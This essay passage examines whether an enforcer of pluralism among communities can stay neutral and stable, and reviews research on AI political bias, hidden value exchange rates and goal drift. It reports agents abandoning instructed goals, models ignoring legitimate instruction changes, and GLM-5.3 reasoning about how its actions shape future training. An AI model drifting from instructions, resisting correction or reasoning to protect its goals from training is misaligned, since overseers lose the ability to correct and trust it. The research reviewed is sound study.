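In the model, weaker members can sometimes stop a would-be ruler. Suppose four members have powers of 10, 5, 4 and 3. The strongest can't beat all the others together, but it is stronger than any two of them. If one of them helped it eliminate a rival, it could then eliminate the helper too. The three weaker members therefore refuse its offers, combine their power of 12 and eliminate it. But a member with more than half the total power eliminates everyone else at once.

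These results depend on conditions that a coalition of communities might not meet. They assume that the stronger side always wins and loses nothing by fighting. If the members divided a fixed pool of resources in proportion to their power, and eliminating the fourth destroyed more than about a quarter of the pool, the other three would do better to leave it alone. The results also assume that winners don't take over the loser's power, although they can in the balance-of-power model described earlier. Finally, the members are assumed to have no principles, whereas communities that valued pluralism for its own sake might protect a neighbour even when they could gain by destroying it.

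Binding promises would change the results, but not always for the better. Four members who could all commit to mutual defence would be safe. But in the original group of three, the third member was safe because the other two couldn't trust each other. If those two could commit never to betray each other, the weaker one would no longer have a reason to refuse the plot, and they could eliminate the third.

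A stricter voting rule can backfire for the same reason. Suppose a group needs more than 60% of the power to eliminate anyone. Two nearly equal members are then safe from each other, since each has only about half. With three nearly equal members, all three would survive under simple majority rule, but under the 60% rule two of them, who together have about 67%, can eliminate the third and remain safe from each other.

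### A coalition that never fails

A coalition that overcame all these difficulties and never failed to enforce the shared rules would very probably be a singleton in Bostrom's broad sense, so communities could create a ruler even if they refused to appoint one. If they want protection from such a coalition, they have to accept some risk that it will fail to enforce the rules. How much protection they get depends on whether members can withdraw their forces, whether any member has a veto, and whether the coalition can reverse its decisions.

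If each community's soldiers obey their own government, the coalition may have nobody to carry out unjust orders. Withdrawal disciplined some of the clearinghouses discussed in the debate about banks. In 1858, many New England banks that disliked the Suffolk system's high-handedness moved to a new rival. Those banks could leave without risking an armed attack, but a community can safely withdraw its army only if it can defend itself alone or if enough others leave with it. The coalition might also keep the right to withdraw in its charter but make it worthless, for example by pooling everyone's weapons in an arsenal that no member can operate alone.

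A veto would prevent the purges in the model, since the victim would have to agree to its own elimination, but it would also let an invader block any action against itself. The coalition could bar accused members from voting on their own cases, but a majority could then get rid of its opponents by accusing them one at a time. Requiring unanimity for new rules and only a majority for enforcing existing ones might work better. The agency that tolerated drugs could then have blocked the ban, at least until the others decided that an old rule against harming neighbours already covered drugs.

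Reversibility matters because even honest members will sometimes punish the wrong community. The plotters in the model can eliminate a member safely because it never comes back. If a punished community keeps its land and some of its weapons, the others must consider that they may later face it as an enemy or need it as an ally. This remains possible after an embargo or a temporary occupation, but is much less likely after permanent disarmament. However, permanent disarmament may be the only measure that works against a community that really is about to conquer its neighbours, and the coalition may have to decide on it before the evidence is clear.

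## Can an enforcer be neutral between ways of life?

Communities could trust an enforcer to punish only the guilty and still complain that it favours their rivals. They might mean that the enforcer is biased in applying the shared rules, for example because it searches monasteries every week and trading cities once a year. Or they might mean that the rules themselves suit some ways of life better than others. A rule that anyone may leave their community at any time hardly affects a trading city, but it stops a monastery from holding anyone to a lifelong vow.

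Auditors could tell these complaints apart by giving the enforcer the same case twice, with the communities' names swapped. If the ruling changes, the enforcer is biased, and the communities can try to correct or replace it. If the ruling stays the same and monasteries still keep losing, they need different rules rather than a more faithful enforcer.

### Aim, effect and treatment

People who argue about whether a state can be neutral often mean different things by the word. Alan Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes several senses, and three of them are useful for judging an enforcer:

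- Neutrality of aim: the enforcer adopts no policy in order to make a particular way of life more or less successful.
- Neutrality of effect: no policy makes one way of life more successful than its rivals, compared with some baseline, unless other policies offset the difference.
- Neutrality of treatment: the enforcer's policies accommodate rival ways of life equally, so each gets the same help and faces the same obstacles.

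Suppose a state, only to raise money, taxes the goods used in one way of life at 15% and those used in a rival one at 25%, and neither way of life gains or loses followers. The tax is neutral in aim. It is also neutral in effect if we measure a way of life's success by how many followers it has. But it isn't neutral in treatment, because the rates differ. The table compares this tax with two of Patten's other examples.

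| Policy | Aim | Effect | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxing the two groups' goods at 15% and 25%, only to raise money | Neutral | Neutral | Not neutral |
| Opening a field to every team sport in a town with many softball players and too few cricketers for a match | Neutral | Not neutral | Neutral |
| Making one church official, only because this strengthens the government's authority | Neutral | Not neutral | Not neutral |

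Patten uses the example of an official church to show that neutrality of aim permits too much. Neutrality of effect would rule out even basic liberties, because they make it harder for dull or unpopular ways of life to keep their followers. An enforcer held to that standard would have to prop up every shrinking community. This would defeat the purpose of enforced pluralism, because Nozick's filter works only if communities that people want to leave are allowed to shrink.

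Neutrality of treatment is the most promising standard for an enforcer. The enforcer could meet it by staying out of a matter altogether, by providing something that nearly every community values, such as defence, or by giving each community a comparable service in its own form. But it is often hard to say what counts as comparable. Exit embassies, for example, could be allocated equally by community or by population. One embassy per community would give a community of 300 people as many officials as one of three million. One per 100,000 people would leave members of small communities with a long and possibly dangerous journey to reach it.

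Patten derives this ideal from a liberal belief that people should have a fair opportunity to live by the values they hold, and he doesn't claim that it is free of values. A state therefore owes no neutrality to a view that would deny others this opportunity, which gives an enforcer a consistent reason not to accommodate would-be conquerors. A peaceful community that believes leaving is a grave sin is a more awkward case. The exit rule protects each member's opportunity by overriding the community's belief, so the enforcer has put individuals before groups. Defenders of enforced pluralism should admit that this is taking a side and argue that it is the right choice.

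For Patten, neutrality is also a strong reason that other reasons can sometimes outweigh. He thinks it matters most on issues such as religion, sexuality, family and culture. Communities are most likely to differ over these issues, so an enforcer would need unusually good grounds for favouring anyone on them.

### Kukathas's objection to Nozick

Nozick says his framework for utopia is equivalent to the minimal state. Kukathas (2012), in *E pluribus plurum*, denies this and argues that the framework would do better with no state. Mark Friedman quotes and answers the argument in *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian.

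One of Kukathas's objections is that even a minimal state needs taxes, which could force out communities that produce little surplus. Suppose a monastery produces 100 a year for each member and needs 98 to live on, while a trading city produces 1,000 and needs 600. A 5% tax on output leaves the monastery with 95 per member, so it has to close or change how it lives, while the city still has 950, far more than it needs. The enforcer could instead tax 5% of each community's surplus, which would cost the monastery only 0.1 per member. But then it would have to decide how much each community needs, and people in the city might argue that they need their opera house as much as the monks need candles.

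Kukathas also points out that a state which protects exit must decide how easy to make it. If the state pays only for the journey, communities that teach few marketable skills will keep more of their members. If it also pays for housing and retraining, it draws people out of those communities at everyone else's expense. He concludes that the state can never be merely a framework, because it "will itself offer to people a way of life". Unlike the other communities, the state can use force to defend itself and reshape society in its own interests.

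Mark Friedman replies that this describes real states, not the ideal one Nozick was defending. Nozick's case depends on whether a minimal state could arise from a well-behaved anarchy without violating anyone's rights, not on whether it would work better than anarchy in practice. Friedman compares the ideal to the Torah's command to pursue justice, which isn't discredited when people act unjustly. He also doubts that anarchy would be any better, since he knows of no territory where an orderly anarchy protects people's rights.

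Friedman's defence may be a fair reading of Nozick, but it is little help to someone who has to build a real enforcer, because it assumes that the enforcer will keep to its charter. It also answers only part of the objection. Even an enforcer that never pursued its own interests would have to set a tax and decide how much help to give people who leave, and its choices would suit some communities better than others. Having no enforcer isn't neutral either, because it favours communities that are strong enough to hold their land, and perhaps their members, by force.

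### Children, the undecided and missionaries

The same difficulty arises in choices that look more technical. In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism*, UniGov's compulsory class tells every child about the other communities and also teaches a "basic non-brainwashed view of the world". The lesson about other communities is fairly easy to defend, because it is meant to make exit possible and every child gets the same one. The worldview is much harder to defend, because a teacher who explains how old the Earth is will contradict some communities and not others. Patten thinks schools can be roughly neutral if they teach knowledge and skills that are useful in many kinds of life. But that works only if nearly everyone values them, and a community that thinks comparing ways of life corrupts children would object even to the lesson about other communities.

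An enforcer could limit the class to the list and directions to the embassy, and let each community write its own entry. Some entries would be misleading, and if the enforcer corrected them, it would again be judging ways of life. Still, the narrow class seems better, because outsiders can check a short list for slant much more easily than a worldview.

UniGov's list always begins with its own capital, which Alexander presents as an inoffensive, neutral home for people who don't want to go anywhere in particular. Kukathas's prediction comes true almost literally here, because the capital must have schools, public holidays and marriage laws, which together make up a way of life that the enforcer runs.

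The capital might also grow very large. Suppose 2.5% of the people in other communities move there each generation because they have no other destination in mind, nobody moves back, and everyone has equally many children. Starting from nothing, the capital would hold 22% of the population after ten generations and about half after 27. Assigning these people to communities by lottery would avoid this, but it might send the atheist lesbian from one conservative Christian community to another. It might be better for several communities to volunteer as hosts and take new arrivals in turn, with everyone free to move on. The volunteers would probably be the communities keenest to recruit, but the enforcer wouldn't have a community of its own to favour.

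The enforcer must also distinguish persuasion from cultural attack. Nozick welcomes missionaries in his framework, while UniGov lets each community refuse broadcasts it doesn't want. Ramsahoye describes how advanced AI could make this conflict worse through propaganda that might exploit each person's psychological weaknesses, or steer a population's thinking so gradually that people experience every step as their own choice. One culture could then take over the rest without military force.

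A community can defend itself by closing its borders and filtering what its members see, but the same walls trap the members, which is the "symmetry problem" described earlier. Aaron Aggarwal, who wrote that part of Ramsahoye's article, adds that the walls cut the community off from outsiders who might show it that it is making a moral mistake. An enforcer that makes the community open up leaves it vulnerable to takeover again. If propaganda keeps improving, communities that want to survive may each have to build higher walls until all of them are sealed, even if no central authority requires it.

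Raising or lowering the walls only exchanges one danger for the other. Aggarwal thinks the only way out is for communities to defend themselves selectively, stopping attacks and letting everything else through, but leaves open whether technology will allow this. The enforcer would also need to define an attack. It might do better to judge the method, since judging the message would hardly work when a community may regard its rival's whole creed as harmful. It could ban impersonation and messages designed to exploit a particular person's weaknesses, while protecting any book or broadcast that an adult member asks for, so that members rather than their leaders would control what gets through.

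This rule would treat all communities alike, although it would help creeds that people seek out and hurt those that depend on isolation. Ramsahoye would go much further and exclude expansionist cultures from the order, or even eliminate them, if the means of cultural attack outpace the defences. An enforcer that did so would give up neutrality of aim, and it might well treat Nozick's peaceful missionaries as enemies.

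### How neutral are AI systems?

Any human official comes from some community, and *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a machine making these decisions couldn't be fully neutral either. A moderate view is still a political position, and staying silent helps whichever side is stronger. Models also learn from data and human feedback that are often slanted. Their answers vary randomly, so a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular case.

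Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality, but most of them suit a chatbot better than a judge. A chatbot can refuse a question, avoid it or present every reasonable view. If an enforcer did that in a dispute over a valley, whoever had soldiers there would keep it. A chatbot can also adopt the user's own bias, but an enforcer can't do that when two communities want opposite rulings. Labelling the bias of an answer, or of the whole system, doesn't help a community that has to obey the ruling. The remaining two proposals are to treat everyone alike, which is close to Patten's neutrality of treatment, and to have many systems with different biases. For an enforcer, the second would mean a panel of judges instead of one.

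Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested for equal treatment in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. The two requests in each pair approached the same topic from opposing political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers were equally thorough, engaged and well supported.

| Model | Even-handedness score |
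|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

GPT-5's grades matched Sonnet 4.5's about 92% of the time, compared with 85% agreement between human graders in a similar exercise. Some of the disagreement was about what even-handedness means. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. A petitioner would have good reason to complain if an enforcer handled their case that way.

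OpenAI used a different measure in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). It wrote about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from charged liberal to charged conservative. A model scored the answers from 0 (least biased) to 1 (most biased), based on faults such as one-sided coverage and stating political opinions as its own. The older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias, partly because few users ask politically slanted questions.

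Emotionally charged questions produced more bias, and charged liberal questions produced more than charged conservative ones. This result is more worrying for an enforcer, because communities would soon learn which style of petition worked best.

Newer models score even higher on this sort of test. In October 2026, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 99% for three Claude 5.5 models, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). In the site's own smaller test, two of those models were even-handed on 34 to 36 of the 36 prompt pairs.

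The results are very different when a model has to choose. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that the research studio Convovo asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections. Grok 4.7 recommended the Republican in 92% of its answers, and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended the Democrat in 97%. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its interface for developers, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. This is a reasonable defence of ChatGPT, but anyone building an enforcer might well start from the developers' version. An earlier Grok scored 96% on Anthropic's test, which doesn't contradict Convovo's result because the versions differ. But a model could write equally good essays for both sides and still nearly always pick the same side, and an enforcer would have to pick.

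Other tests measure where models stand politically, but their results depend on where the centre is, and a judge in the middle of one community's politics could be an extremist by another's standards. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of about 148,000 texts that six models wrote on 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, and only Grok clearly stood apart. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models leaned left on a conservative-to-liberal scale, while Grok leaned slightly right, though not by a statistically significant margin.

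Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly see popular models as left-leaning, and that a small change to the prompt can make many models more neutral, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Whoever writes the prompt could presumably remove that neutrality just as easily.

A model may also understand some communities better than others. Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, measured how well ten models predicted political parties' texts in 37 languages. The models predicted texts from far-right and nationalist parties less well than those from social-democratic ones. Predictability correlated with translation quality. Further training to follow instructions barely changed the pattern, so it probably comes from the text the models were first trained on. An enforcer with this problem might misread an unusual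 community's petition even if it didn't prefer anyone's way of life.

### Whose lives count for more?

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that models don't openly state. They made models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people in different countries, and worked out how much value the choices implied. For each country *X*, they fitted a curve to the value of saving *N* lives:

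U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

The exchange rate between two countries' lives is the ratio of the numbers of lives at which their curves reach the same value. If *a* is 1 for both countries and *b* is 2.3 higher for one of them, one life there is worth about ten in the other, because e^2.3 is about 10. GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although its answer to a direct question might be that it has no such preference. Mazeika and colleagues also found that the values of larger models were more similar to one another, which is a problem for a panel of AI judges because their biases would cancel out only if they differed.

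Later work suggests these exchange rates are less fixed than they look. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models similar choices, both alone and within a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the models' preferences barely changed. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest, and rankings of human lives in different regions were among the less stable. An enforcer like this might have no permanent favourite and still value the same village differently in a news report than in a school essay.

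A model's stated preferences also don't necessarily affect everything it does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, found consistent preferences in seven models and then promised them preferred or less preferred outcomes, such as saving people of a particular nationality, for winning a writing competition. Judges favoured the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no different from chance. Directly urging the models to try hard raised the figure for that version to 76.8%, so they were able to write better. This is good evidence that a model won't work harder for the people it ranks higher. It is much less reassuring about an enforcer, which would sometimes have to decide whom to rescue first, because the preferences do appear when models choose between outcomes.

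None of these tests put a model in command of an army or asked it to rule on communities that would gain by deceiving it, so they can't show how it would behave once nobody could overrule it. Anthropic's test and much of OpenAI's also concern American politics, where the two parties have far more in common than a monastery and a society of digital minds. Even a score of 99% would be less reassuring in a court. If that meant an enforcer mishandled 1% of 100,000 exit petitions a year, 1,000 people would be harmed, and we couldn't tell from the score whether most of them came from the same few communities.

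A perfect score would show only that the judge applied the rules without bias. Such a judge would charge the monastery and the city the same 5% tax, and the monastery would close. Communities could discover that the rules favored some of them only by seeing which ones shrank under faithful enforcement. They would then have to decide whether the rules had treated those communities unfairly or people had preferred to live elsewhere.

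## Would a single enforcer's values change over time?

An enforcer that applies the shared rules without bias this year might not do so in a hundred years, even if nobody bribes it, threatens it or takes it over. Its staff or software will change, and it will face cases that its founders never imagined. This value drift can be harder to notice than a coup, because every step may seem reasonable to whoever takes it.

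### Drift in a human organisation

Suppose the enforcer is an organisation that loses 5% of its staff each year. After 50 years, less than 8% of the founding staff will remain. Most of their successors will only have read about the wars that persuaded people to create an enforcer. They also won't be a random sample of the communities, since people who enjoy inspecting and commanding others are more likely to apply.

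Assadi considers turnover a major reason why human values change, because people die and their successors often disagree with them. How much this matters among rulers is less clear. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), in which Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine how long AI could keep an institution stable, cites Bryan Caplan's view that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

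An enforcer's mandate can also grow. Officers who search a community for hidden weapons will sometimes find forced labour or a dangerous laboratory instead, and people will ask why the officers don't act. Each new task may save lives, and the specialists hired for it will have a reason to keep it going. After enough new tasks, the staff may come to see their job as looking after everyone's welfare, with the ban on conquest as one small part of it.

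Officials can reinterpret a mandate even if its wording stays the same. Suppose they first rule that a community may not lock its gates. Later they rule that confiscating a member's savings is as bad as locking the gates, then that a large debt can be as bad, and finally that teaching children to fear the outside world can be too. Each ruling resembles the previous one, but the last gives the enforcer a say in every school. Officials could just as easily drift towards doing too little, by letting communities delay leavers for a week, then a month, then a year.

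Departments may also push the organisation towards different goals. If budgets depend on the number of violations found, the department that protects the right to exit gains funding by counting doubtful cases, and officers who count them get promoted. A single enforcer would face this pressure even without outside competitors, because it comes from inside. Good records and independent courts might slow all these changes, but a human enforcer would be unlikely to keep the same values for several centuries.

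### Drift in an AI system

An AI enforcer wouldn't have to retire, but it would have to keep learning. Its developers might retrain it to recognise a new weapon and accidentally change how it treats petitions. It might also modify itself. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes how an agent can become less safe by changing its model, memory, tools or working procedures. For example, a model that trains itself may refuse fewer harmful requests, and an agent's stored experiences may override its original constraints.

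This can happen without an attacker. *SEABench* (2026), a test for agents that modify themselves, starts from the observation that an agent may drift because it focuses on succeeding at its current task or generalizes too broadly from a user's feedback. After dealing with one dishonest petitioner, for example, an enforcer might learn to distrust everyone from the same community.

Memory alone can be enough to make a model's behaviour less safe. In one test in *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025), unsafe behaviour appeared only when models had a store of past experiences. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents learned from harmless tasks in a household environment, and researchers checked every 20 steps how often harmful requests succeeded. The success rate rose sharply at first, and no model returned to its original level of safety. In runs of more than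 800 steps, safety continued to decline.

An enforcer with many copies could also see its values drift through selection among them. Suppose 1% of its inspectors are slightly hastier than the rest and close more cases. If managers favour fast inspectors, so that the number of hasty ones grows 10% a year relative to the rest, they will make up half of all inspectors after about 48 years and 99% after a century. This can happen without any inspector changing its values or any manager preferring haste to fairness.

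Something similar happens in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding some of its behaviour. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. An earlier toy model in *Physics of RL* suggests that more varied training makes a model more likely to reason about how to get rewards. An enforcer needs varied training because communities differ, but that training might teach it to do whatever its assessors reward instead of protecting the communities.

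### Can error correction keep values fixed?

Finnveden and colleagues think all this drift is avoidable in principle. They argue that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their first reason is that an institution could store exact copies of an AI mind and ask it about new dilemmas. Writing doesn't allow this, because it preserves only a small part of what its authors thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a modern dilemma, for example.

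Computers occasionally corrupt data, but extra copies make this much less of a problem. Suppose each copy of a piece of data has a chance *p* of corruption in a year, and the institution restores all the copies every year to match the majority. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

3p²(1 − p) + p³

If *p* is 1%, this is about 0.03%. With five copies it falls to 0.001%, and with seven to about 0.00003%. These figures hold only if errors are independent, so the institution should keep the copies far apart in case an earthquake destroys a whole data centre.

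Finnveden and colleagues recognise that perfect storage isn't enough to stop drift, because a program that learns can change its values while running exactly as written. The institution could protect an AI system's goals if they were kept in a separate file, but the system's values might instead be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, as human values seem to be. New experience could then change them.

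The proposed remedy is to give the most authority to the systems that have changed least. For a difficult case, the enforcer could start a fresh copy of its original judge and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also give several copies the same evidence in different orders. If their rulings depended on the order, that would suggest something other than their values was deciding the case. Inspectors that needed long memories could work under supervisors with shorter ones, and the enforcer could regularly test and reset them all.

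A vote would remove much of the random drift. If each of eleven judges independently has a 10% chance of ruling wrongly, the chance that most of them do is only about 0.03%. But if one judge falls for a new argument because of a flaw they all share, the other ten probably will too. Supervision has limits too. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that drift is hard to catch as it happens, because it develops through actions that each look plausible. A supervisor who knows little about a case may be the least able to tell that something has gone wrong.

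Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution that still feared drift could avoid whatever causes it. The institution could refuse to consider certain arguments, or stop philosophical and even technological progress. If it had enough power, it could also stop everyone else from investigating ideas it considered dangerous. An enforcer that did this would destroy much of the pluralism it was supposed to protect, since many communities exist to pursue ideas that others find disturbing.

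Finnveden and colleagues conclude that, more likely than not, an institution could eliminate nearly all internal drift if it wanted to. They are less confident about this than about storing information, and they say they can't rule out every possible source of drift. They assess only whether this is feasible and don't predict that anyone will do it.

### Where would such an institution come from?

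The argument assumes a "dominant institution" that has uncontested military and economic power, at least for a time, and wants to keep it. The institution could produce as many loyal AI systems as it needed to watch everyone closely enough to stop anyone from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution or escaping into space. Such an institution is very close to a single enforcer, although an enforcer of pluralism would need to use its power sparingly.

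Dominance also helps keep the institution's values stable. A dominant institution can use slow AI systems that it understands well, because it can forbid anyone else to use better ones. An enforcer that had to keep up with heavily armed communities might have to adopt new systems before testing them properly. The enforcer's values would therefore be most stable when the communities were least able to resist it.

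In their defence of liberalism, Goldstein and Salib reply that no such institution has ever existed, and that the important question is whether and how one could arise. They see lock-in as mainly an institutional problem, not a technological one. Elections, the separation of powers and individual rights exist partly to stop anyone from becoming dominant, and it isn't clear why people who benefit from these protections would give them up.

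Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals might do so to secure a compromise. They could build AI systems that pursued a mixture of their goals and give those systems the power to enforce the deal. The founders also wouldn't have to commit for a million years at once, because they could make an arrangement stable for a few decades and strengthen it later. Goldstein and Salib answer that liberal societies already have contracts, elections and legislation to make promises believable, and they doubt that people would prefer something so much stronger and longer-lasting.

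They are right that stable software doesn't explain how anyone would gain uncontested power. The lack of historical examples is weaker evidence because, as Finnveden and colleagues point out, a world government hasn't been technologically feasible for very long. But their reply is little reassurance to someone who wants a single enforcer, because that person is proposing to create a dominant institution on purpose and needs to know what would happen to its values afterwards.

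### What happens to current AI agents?

Researchers have begun to measure drift in language-model agents, which carry out long tasks with tools such as web browsers or trading software. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had four models manage portfolios in a simulated stock market. Each model was instructed either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions, and then received news stories and emails that favoured the opposite goal without directly ordering it to switch.

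The researchers repeated each test with 20 random variations and calculated a drift score. An agent that invested 80% of its budget in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% under pressure scored 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. After 30 simulated quarters, agents given a simple instruction to maximise profit scored between 0.51 and 0.93, while those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. More forceful instructions, which told the agents to ignore every other aim, greatly reduced the drift.

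In another test, agents had to pursue profit temporarily before returning to their real goal of cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from that goal after only 16 steps of pursuing profit, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed close to it even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). Across the models, agents were worse at selling unsuitable stocks they already held than at avoiding buying new ones. An enforcer with the same weakness might stop seizing territory when an emergency ended but fail to return what it had already taken.

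Arike and colleagues suspected agents were imitating their own earlier behaviour. To test this, they replaced the temporary phase with one long message that repeated a single token, and nearly all the drift scores fell substantially. When they instead filled the record with meaningless replies from the agent, drift increased with the number of replies. They call this suggestive because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant. If they are right, an enforcer could drift by following its own precedents, much as human officials do.

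Newer models resist pressure better but can still inherit drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) used the same stock market to test models including GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some tests, a newer model took over from GPT-4o mini and could see the older model's record of drifting.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 steps under pressure | The newer models showed almost no drift |
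| Taking over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps | Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently kept to the original goal |
| Taking over from GPT-4o mini ten steps after a 32-step temporary goal had ended | Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the original goal within ten steps |
| Continuing the model's own work after a change to its original instructions | GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not |

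Replacing a drifting enforcer with a better model might therefore fail if the replacement learned its job from the old one's files. The results also somewhat support Finnveden and colleagues' remedy, because a fresh judge without those files would have nothing to imitate. But an enforcer needs some of its files to remember which communities hid weapons last time.

A model can also drift towards values it already has. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three models a series of 12 programming tasks and repeated each experiment ten times. In one experiment, the models had instructions to save time by reusing an earlier login check, while comments in the code favoured repeating the check to improve security. GPT-5 mini followed its instructions at first but broke them in every run by the ninth task. When the instructions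 favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted very little.

An enforcer of pluralism must often leave people alone when it could protect them from something, so the model's preference for security could be a problem in that role, even though many people would welcome it. If the enforcer's training had taught it to prevent harm above all, each sad case might make it a little more willing to intervene. An enforcer could also drift in other directions. One of the models, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting privacy when comments encouraged it to.

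### How much do these experiments prove?

The experiments show that drift can happen, but they are very weak evidence of how an enforcer would behave over centuries. The agents got their goals from written instructions, whereas an enforcer might acquire many of its goals in training. The agents traded imaginary stocks or wrote small pieces of code, and none governed anyone. Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room and found that the effect of an inherited record depended heavily on the setting. Developers have since released stronger models, which may drift less, or only under conditions these tests don't include.

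Even a perfect record in such tests would leave a lot of doubt. In 240 runs of the tests with a temporary goal, drift never led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to buy an unsuitable stock. If those runs were independent, we could say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate was below about 1.2% per run. But at a rate of 1.2%, it would have a 70% chance of failing at least once in 100 runs, and an enforcer might face that many comparable situations in a morning.

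In the earlier example with 1,000 communities, the enforcer's chance of failing badly had to be below 1% a year. Establishing this with 95% confidence from observation alone would take about 300 years of enforcement without a failure. People could run simulations instead, but those would have to include the strange situations that cause failures. Finnveden and colleagues add that testers may be unable to generate some situations, and that a disloyal system might behave badly only in those.

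### Stability or correction

An enforcer that passed every such test and never drifted would preserve its founders' mistakes along with their values. If they had taught it that a "member" of a community must have a human body, then a thousand years later it would still reject Tamsin's petition to leave her community's computers. Fresh copies of the original judge wouldn't help her, because they would all have learned the same definition.

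The enforcer can recover from mistakes like this only if someone or something can change how it understands its task. But the same power could also replace a correct understanding with a wrong one, either deliberately, as in capture, or by honest error. Its founders therefore can't rule out drift without also preventing the enforcer from correcting its mistakes.

Finnveden and colleagues offer some ways to distinguish learning from drift. One is to summarise an experienced judge's reasoning for a fresh copy of the same judge. If the fresh copy is confident that the experienced judge has broken a rule it never wanted broken, the experienced judge has probably drifted. This test would flag many bad changes, but also some good ones. For example, a judge with the outlook of the American union's founders might conclude that a later judge had betrayed the union by refusing to return people who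 had escaped from slavery.

Finnveden and colleagues also suggest letting only a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection, change an institution. That seems better than letting any experience change the enforcer or letting nothing change it. But the approved processes can still make mistakes, and those mistakes matter more as real corrections become rarer.

Suppose reviewers accept 90% of proposals that would fix a mistake in the enforcer's understanding and 5% of those that would introduce one. If 100 out of 1,000 proposals would fix a mistake and the rest would introduce one, the reviewers accept 90 good changes and 45 bad ones. Once the enforcer has few mistakes left, perhaps only 10 out of 1,000 would fix one, and they accept 9 good changes and about 50 bad ones. This invented example is a reason to make an enforcer easy to correct at first and harder later.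 But a new technology can suddenly make an old definition wrong, as digital minds did in Tamsin's case, and by then the enforcer might be too hard to correct.

Early mistakes may also last longer than anyone intends. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the behaviour developers choose for current models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. OpenAI writes its guidelines for models up to three months ahead, and Anthropic expects its own to change in important ways. An enforcer developed from today's models might inherit habits from guidelines their writers considered temporary.

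Goldstein and Salib value democracy partly because it can correct mistakes without anyone knowing the right answer in advance. Voters only need to notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge. Communities might also be able to tell that an enforcer was failing without agreeing on what it should do instead. But they couldn't remove an enforcer stronger than all of them together unless it let them.

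Menon and colleagues warn that AI agents which resist drift may also be less corrigible, meaning less willing to accept correction. An enforcer with stable values might therefore resist people's attempts to correct them. When the researchers changed the instructions in a test, two of the models kept pursuing the old goal even though the change was legitimate. The researchers couldn't tell whether these models had missed the change or ignored it.

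A more capable system might deliberately resist changes to its values. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its actions will affect later training. The model seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted, but they warn that similar reasoning could preserve goals that developers don't want.

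Stored copies may be more useful for undoing bad corrections than for preventing all change. If the communities kept the enforcer's earlier versions, they could try a new reading of its task for ten years, compare the results and restore an earlier version if the new reading had done harm. They would need to keep the copies where the enforcer couldn't alter them, and the new version would have to be willing to step down.

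## Who could capture the enforcer, and what could prevent it?

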